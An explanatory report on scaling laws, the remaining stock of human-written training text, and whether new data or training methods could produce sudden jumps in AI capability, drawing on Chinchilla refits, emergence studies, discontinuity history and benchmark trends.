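# Whether new data types or training methods could produce sudden gains in AI capability

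## How data, computing power and training method set what a model can do

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write, answer questions and produce code by predicting text. They have improved mainly because developers trained bigger models on more text with more computing power. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, training GPT-4 took about ten thousand times as much computation as training the barely coherent GPT-2. But text written by people is finite, and Epoch AI puts the usable public stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens, the units of text that models process. It is unclear whether a shortage of data will slow progress, or whether a new source of data, machine-generated text or a new training method could make AI capability rise abruptly.

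Whether new data types or training methods could produce sudden gains depends on how strongly data affects a model's ability. Researchers have been measuring that relationship since 2020, at least for the first stage of training.

### One training run

Suppose a developer wants a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These start out random, and training then sets their values. The developer gathers 200 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about 0.8 of an English word, so the text contains about 160 billion words. A vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 different tokens is enough to represent all of it.

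Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model processes a stretch of text and, at every position, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 10 per cent means a loss of 2.30, 50 per cent a loss of 0.69, and 100 per cent a loss of zero. The software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then moves on to the next stretch. A model that gives all 32,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of about 10.4. By the end of this run, the average loss should be near 2.1.

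Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the usual way to estimate it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Hence C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The imagined run takes about 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

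After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for successful attempts at a task, and further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The formulas below describe pretraining only.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves as size, data and compute grew. With ample data and compute, doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%. A formula fitted to such curves is called a scaling law. Theirs implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years likewise had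 few training tokens for their size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to very different advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this law to the final losses:

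L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable (nobody can tell from the words "the winner was" which name comes next). A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having a limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the predicted loss for the imagined run is 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28, or 2.13.

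With a fixed compute budget, doubling N means halving D, so one penalty shrinks while the other grows, and their total is lowest somewhere in between. A model at that point is compute-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly the same at every budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found a ratio of about 20, with 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one of 1 trillion. With ten times the compute, the optimal model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of 20 was measured on particular models and text, and no theory requires it.

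DeepMind researchers tested the rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing power as Gopher but more data and a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had gone wrong because of its learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly parameter adjustments shrink during training. Later work mostly points to other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) showed that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a very small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla results with that omission, at the small sizes Kaplan and colleagues used, they got nearly the same answer as the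 earlier study. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the gap to uncounted computation in the last layer, too long a warm-up and optimiser settings that did not suit every model size. Both papers arrive at Chinchilla's rule, though their explanations differ in detail.

### What ten times more text would buy

The constants in the formula have held up less well than the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the results of the paper's other two methods. The refit implies about 20. The 2022 team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. The paper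 had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions or trillions. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data separately and again found that size and data should grow together, but with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than the one first reported.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, and ten times as much text of the same sort became available. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the constants.

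| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | The same, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Data term at 150 trillion tokens | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
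| Fall in loss | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

With the published constants, the extra 135 trillion tokens lower the data term from about 0.08 to about 0.04, compared with an irreducible loss of 1.69. With the re-fitted constants, the reduction is less than half as large. Even unlimited data could only eliminate the data term, which would lower the loss by about 0.08 under the published constants and perhaps only 0.03 under the re-fitted ones.

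*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent scaling laws have errors of 0.5 to 0.6 per cent when predicting the loss of training runs left out of the fit. At this level of loss, that is about 0.01, more than half the gain predicted by the re-fit. The paper's own law, which uses a different formula and different text, puts the irreducible loss, E, at 0.5. Because the estimate of E depends on the fit, claims about how close models are to that floor deserve less trust than claims about the next doubling.

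### Training past the optimum

Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. That rule gives the lowest loss for a training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which rises with the model's size. Llama 3-70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of released models. Under the rule of 20, the same compute would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. By the re-fitted constants, the larger model's loss would have been only about 0.01 lower, and generating each token would have taken more than three times as much compute. Training a smaller model on more text than the optimum is called overtraining, and it is usually sensible for a product with many users. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining also makes sense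 for models that generate many answers to each question, once the budget includes the compute for those answers.

Overtraining has spread quickly. Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in openly released models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model of 2025, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, so its ratio is 15.5 tokens per total parameter or 484 per active parameter. Huang and colleagues report a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among models of 1 to 10 billion parameters that use all of them for every token. Overtraining uses text much faster than the compute-optimal rule would, about three times as fast in the Llama example, so any shortage of text would come sooner.

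### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall of 0.04 in the loss can come from a large gain in one skill, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the result of a calculation, and that the probability a model gives to the right result rises from 2 per cent to 90 per cent, with no change anywhere else. The average loss falls by about 0.04. It would fall by the same amount if every right token became 4 per cent likelier than before, which might add no new ability.

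Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with nearly equal compute. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 to 0.06 lower, depending on the constants. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent, and averaged 65.1 per cent on the BIG-bench tasks, compared with 54.4 per cent. Not all of this gain came from the better split between model size and data, since Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer. On college mathematics, accuracy fell from 37 to 32 per cent. Lower loss usually brings better performance, but the size of the drop in loss is a poor guide to which skills improve, or by how much.

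If the curve is so flat that lowering the loss by 0.04 takes ten times as much text, a method that achieves the same reduction without new text is worth as much as a tenfold increase in data.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

The formula includes only the quantity of data, measured in tokens. From Llama 2-70B to Llama 3-70B, for example, the training text grew from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens while the model size stayed at 70 billion parameters.

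Data quality is how well the text shows a skill. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages linked from the forum Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. A text's source is an unreliable guide to its quality. In 2022 Epoch AI assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. It later raised its estimate of the stock of such text fivefold, because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text, which is far more plentiful, can be better training data than curated collections.

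Coverage is the range of skills and facts that appear in the data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that C4, a widely used collection of web text, contains no code because its filter removes every document with a curly brace. Training on another trillion tokens prepared the same way would do little to improve a model's programming, however clean the prose.

### Where a new kind of data or method enters

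In the simplest case, new data acts like more of the old data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats repeated, paraphrased and machine-written text this way, multiplying each such token by a coefficient between 0 and 1 before adding it to D. Under this treatment, the new text can extend a limited supply, but average loss still follows the same flattening curve, so it cannot improve abruptly. The table above shows that even a tenfold increase in data would lower it only slightly.

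Other improvements change the constants. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for data quality to the Chinchilla formula and found that better data reduces the model size, and so the compute, needed for a given loss. They varied quality by adding noise, a crude stand-in for the difference between a good explanation and a bad one. Huang and colleagues tested feeding the model's final internal state for each token into its input for the next, and found that this works like having 1.14 times the parameters. At a fixed model size, it saved up to 48 per cent of the compute. But when they let the size vary, an ordinary model enlarged to use the same compute did slightly better. Such gains arrive as soon as a developer adopts the method and can save a lot of money, but the penalty terms limit how far they can lower the loss. A sudden gain would need one unusually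 large improvement, or many arriving together.

Raising the exponents in the scaling law would bring larger gains, because the advantage grows with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future methods should try to do this, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) may have found a way in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used much stronger regularisation, which restrains the parameters to keep a model from memorising its training text. Their exponent for model size was 1.02, compared with 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study. At 1.02, doubling the parameters would halve the part of the model's error that comes from its limited size, while at 0.34 it would cut that part by a fifth. The two exponents are not directly comparable, since Kim, Kotha and colleagues held the data at 200 million tokens and trained on it repeatedly, and nobody knows whether theirs would hold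 at the scale of a commercial model. A better exponent might make little visible difference in small experiments, but a developer that immediately applied it to the largest training run it could afford could still see a big gain in a single generation of models.

Finally, the thing being predicted may change. L is the loss on text like the training text, so a law fitted to prose doesn't predict the loss on programs, or the success rate of a model rewarded for solving problems. Some ability does carry over. Kaplan and colleagues found that as loss on the training text fell, loss on other collections of text fell with it, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. However, those collections were books, Wikipedia and web pages, all much closer to the training data than code is to C4. If the old data contained almost no examples of a skill, the first good supply could quickly take a model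 from failure to competence, even if its average loss on ordinary text barely changed. An abrupt gain is more plausible by this route than by the others, though mainly in the skills that the new data or reward covers.

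## What counts as a sudden gain

A gain in one skill, such as programming, can look abrupt on a test of that skill but unremarkable on a loss curve. Whether a gain counts as sudden therefore depends on the measure and on what people would have expected from its earlier trend.

### Level jumps and changes of pace

Suppose the best models gain 8 points a year on a broad index of ability. Then a new training method raises the best score by 12 points at once, after which the score goes back to rising by 8 points a year. This is a level jump, a one-off rise far above what the earlier trend predicted. The field then stays a year and a half ahead of that trend.

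Now suppose instead that the score starts to rise by 16 points a year and keeps doing so. This is a change of pace, a lasting increase in the rate at which capability grows. After six months the best score is only 4 points above the old trend, which is easy to mistake for noise. After three years it is 24 points above, twice the gain from the level jump. A single method can produce both a level jump and a change of pace.

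The size of jump that counts as a sudden gain is a matter of choice. For AI, a reasonable threshold is a single jump equal to a year of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure that covers many skills. Record-breaking models usually come only months apart, so an ordinary release would not meet this threshold. A change in the rate of progress has to last through several releases before anyone can distinguish it from chance.

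Some apparent sudden gains come from how capability is measured or when models are released. A common example is a steep rise in scores on a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the score stays near zero while models are too weak for them, then climbs quickly towards 100 per cent, even when ability rises at a constant rate. The scoring method can also produce a jump, for instance if an answer with one wrong digit earns no credit. Release timing can have the same effect. When several developers publish record models in the same month after a quiet half-year, a chart of record scores shows a jump, although the work behind the models may have progressed steadily.

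### Counting in years of earlier progress

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, describes how to measure the size of a jump. The group calculates how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is a 95-year discontinuity, the group's word for a jump in level. The subtraction also avoids counting progress that merely catches up with the trend after a long gap. If a century passes with no progress and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

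The calculation needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend for comparison. The researchers treated trends as linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed some other curve. They generally did not accept that a new, faster trend had begun until the third point, after two jumps in a row. A jump of at least ten years counted as substantial, and a jump of at least a hundred years counted as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

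AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the method to 38 historical trends. It found at least one substantial jump in 20 of them and at least one large jump in 15. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The table lists some of the cases, including the two from AI.

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
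| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years, or 11 to 13 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
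| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 years |

The *Great Eastern* has two entries because how early it came depends on the assumed trend. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had followed a curve that kept getting steeper, and by that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were a very large jump in energy per weight, but the researchers found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

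Steady progress can also cause a real jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Some AI skills may work the same way. A model that gets nine steps of a ten-step job right is of little use for doing the job unattended, but a modest improvement could make it useful.

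Jumps often came with changes in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Of the 38 trends, 15 changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. This quick count needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

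These figures can't give the odds of a jump in AI. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32 per cent that had a large, robust one is at most an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that about 4 technologies in 50 had a big jump, assuming that a third of the 12 apparent ones would survive closer study. A ten-year bar is also too coarse for AI. The AlexNet comparison used two years of contest results, and today's broad indexes of language-model ability go back only to about 2022.

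### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known evidence for abrupt gains in language models. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter model. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

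Some training methods followed the same pattern. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to drop it. But the size at which a method starts to help can change. Another team soon got instruction-following to work in smaller models of a different design, and Wei and colleagues noted that better data might bring out an ability with less compute.

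Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the leaps come mainly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

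| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of errors falls evenly, but the share of perfect answers stays low and then shoots up.

The researchers tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability seemed to appear abruptly under all-or-nothing scoring, but it rose smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got a perfect answer, though too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right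 answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still flat. But they said this improvement didn't let anyone predict where accuracy would take off. A leap in perfect answers is also a real leap in usefulness for somebody who needs a correct sum, because a number with one wrong digit is useless to them. Schaeffer and colleagues did undermine the idea that such leaps must come without warning.

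Later work has found sudden improvements that remain under a finer score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, which is a continuous measure. If that holds generally, anything that lowers the loss past such a threshold, including better data, could cause an ability to appear.

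Chance can also make a gain look sudden. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of a model to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many model sizes the copies fell into two groups, one good at adding longer numbers than those in training and the other poor at it. Picking one copy at each size could therefore give either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sharp gains during training to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens it needs for a task. That study used models of 14 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

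*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported sudden gains but not all. For new claims, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checking whether the jump survives a different score, a different subset of the questions and a different prompt wording, and whether something inside the model changed too. Some abrupt gains in single skills are therefore probably real. They need not produce an abrupt overall gain, because the average of hundreds of skills can rise smoothly if each arrives suddenly but at a different time.

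### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The second was the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The study used its logarithm, so that steady exponential growth gives a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two indexes itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a coding test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

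They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third allowed a single break at whatever date best fit the data. The other five bent upwards, from a gently accelerating line through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

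A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit the past, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the Epoch index, they first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. Then they added one more model, refitted and predicted again, continuing to the end of the data. They repeated the process with the data prepared in four ways, and the main conclusions stayed the same. One of the four filled in a value for every day between record-setting models, so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

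Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of lines predicted those three best overall, giving reasoning models both a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as fast as the other models'. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break. On any one measure, several curves that accelerate gradually, with no jump, also predicted well. The cause is uncertain too, because developers began using more computation to answer questions and much more reinforcement learning within the same few months. The three measures that sped up also largely test mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML V2 has not been a focus of that training, which may explain why its trend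 stayed steady. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

### Steady gains across ordinary work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group looked at a much wider range of tasks. They had 41 language models attempt examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in each occupation, who were not told that AI had written the answers, gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

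Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways in which automation could arrive. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each improvement in AI takes a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success. If it falls gently, each improvement raises success a little on nearly all tasks. They found a gentle decline. Around the average success rate of 60 per cent, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. When they reanalysed METR's data, the slope was four times as steep. Making a task ten times as long would cut success from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent with METR's slope, and to 43 per cent with theirs.

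Subject alone does not seem to explain the difference, since the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was close to the overall average. The researchers suspect the kind of task matters. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have a definite right answer, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in spring 2024 to over 70 per cent by autumn 2025. Progress looks far more dramatic when measured by the length of task that models could do at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months in the same data. Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success increases that length a lot. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate for this reason.

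The study gives stronger evidence that gains were broad than that their pace stayed constant. Its main trend line is assumed to be straight in log-odds, although separate estimates for each quarter lie near it. The newest models date from August 2025, and every task had to fit in a short prompt, with an answer of at most 700 words. The study didn't cover long jobs that involve files, software or repeated attempts, where reasoning models may have gained most. Progress could speed up sharply in mathematics and programming while remaining steadier elsewhere.

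### One gain, two baselines

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, is a good test of the one-year bar. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored 135.9 in September 2024, 5.9 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 12 weeks earlier. The record had previously risen from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 5.9 points would take about 1.8 years. It took 12 weeks, which put o1-preview about a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend.

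Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a different baseline. It puts growth in the best score after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that earlier rate, the same 5.9 points amount to about nine months of progress, and the jump shrinks to about six months. So o1-preview was a level jump only by the first baseline.

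The first baseline is based on two models and treats the slow progress after GPT-4 as normal, which makes later gains look larger. The second is probably fairer. With either baseline, the claim that progress sped up is easier to defend than the claim that it jumped. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 31 points above o1-preview two years earlier. That is between 15 and 16 points a year, about twice the earlier rate under the second baseline and more than four times the earlier rate under the first.

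### A steep benchmark in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. According to the foundation's results pages, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

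Under the AI Impacts method, the July score cannot count as a jump, because there was only one earlier point and so no trend. By September there was a short trend of about 7.4 percentage points a month. At that rate the next 32.5 points would have taken a little over four months, but they took about six weeks, so Astra was roughly three months early. But Astra was not early if the scores are treated as success rates and converted to odds (the ratio of success to failure), because the odds roughly tripled every month up to July and grew slightly more slowly afterwards.

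The broad index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the recent trend of 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore a steep gain on one benchmark in a field that was already advancing fast. The size of that gain also depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Measuring from March's 0.5 per cent to the higher score would have made the gain look 37 points larger, even though the model was the same.

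## How much human-written text is left

While scores on the broad capability indexes were climbing, training sets were growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The amount of text on the web probably grows by no more than 10 per cent a year, so training sets will eventually catch up with it unless their growth slows. How soon depends on how much usable text there is. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it heavily in 2024.

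### Counting the text on the web

The researchers first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, and measured the share of pages containing each one in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied a lot from word to word. Their median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

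An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A token is about four bytes. Combining these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers treated each value as a range and ran simulations, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Two other counts help to check this. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens by the same paper's estimate. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), an independent blog post, puts it at 100 trillion or more and notes that the archive leaves out PDFs and anything behind a login. For an upper bound, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text internet users upload, including text that search engines can't reach. They put it at 180 to 500 trillion tokens for 2024, and adding up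 yearly totals over the history of the internet gives about 3,100 trillion.

Much of the raw web is junk or duplicated text. To allow for this, the researchers looked at how much web text other teams had kept when their models performed best, and concluded that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated text is good enough to train on. They also allowed for training on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size, but reaching the top of that range would take an impractical number of passes, so the researchers capped the factor at five.

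Suppose a developer keeps 20% of the text and training on it repeatedly triples its value. The 510 trillion raw tokens then become 306 trillion effective ones. Epoch AI estimates about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In this example, only about 100 trillion of the tokens are distinct, and the rest are repeats.

### When training sets would catch up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by giving equal weight to two forecasts. One starts from the largest datasets of 2024, which typically had about 10 trillion tokens, and applies the historical growth rate. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so training sets grow with the square root of compute. In the median projection, training sets become as large as the stock of human-written text in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP for a single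 run. The 80% interval is 2026 to 2032.

Even a large error in the estimated size of the stock would move this date by only a few years. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, a stock ten times larger would last about 2.6 years longer. The researchers also considered whether Common Crawl contains too much English. About 45 per cent of its pages are in English, but by another count the share for the whole web is 20 per cent. Correcting for this would make the stock at most 2.25 times larger, which would add less than a year.

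Overtraining brings forward the date when training sets catch up with the stock of human-written text. With five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, a run with the same compute needs about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five), and the projected date is 2027. With a hundred times the usual ratio, the run needs ten times as much text, and the projected date is 2025. Epoch AI took these ratios from a simple model of developers' profits, in which overtraining by as much as a hundred times can be profitable if demand responds strongly enough to better and cheaper models.

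### Why the first forecast was wrong

The same group had expected a shortage much earlier. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Epoch AI's later account gives the date for high-quality text as 2024. The forecast was based on a stock of only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

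Two findings raised the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The first, described earlier, was that well-filtered web text is valuable, which increased the stock fivefold. The second was that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate grew because researchers had learned to make better use of existing text, not because they had found more, and another advance of that kind could also push back the 2028 date.

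### What developers have published

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the compute-optimal amount of data doubles each year. Starting from Qwen3, training sets would reach 288 trillion tokens in 2028, which is about the central estimate of the stock. They would pass the low estimate of 100 trillion after a year and a half, and the high estimate of 1,000 trillion after almost five years.

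The token counts published in 2026 are well below that path. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models and 32 trillion for the smaller. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Compared with a stock of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
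| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 3% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

DeepSeek trained its larger model, with 49 billion active parameters, on almost the same amount of text as its smaller one, with 13 billion. Under the compute-optimal rule, the larger model would have received far more. The developers may have trained both on one prepared collection, in which case the amount of prepared text, rather than the compute budget, determined how long the larger model trained.

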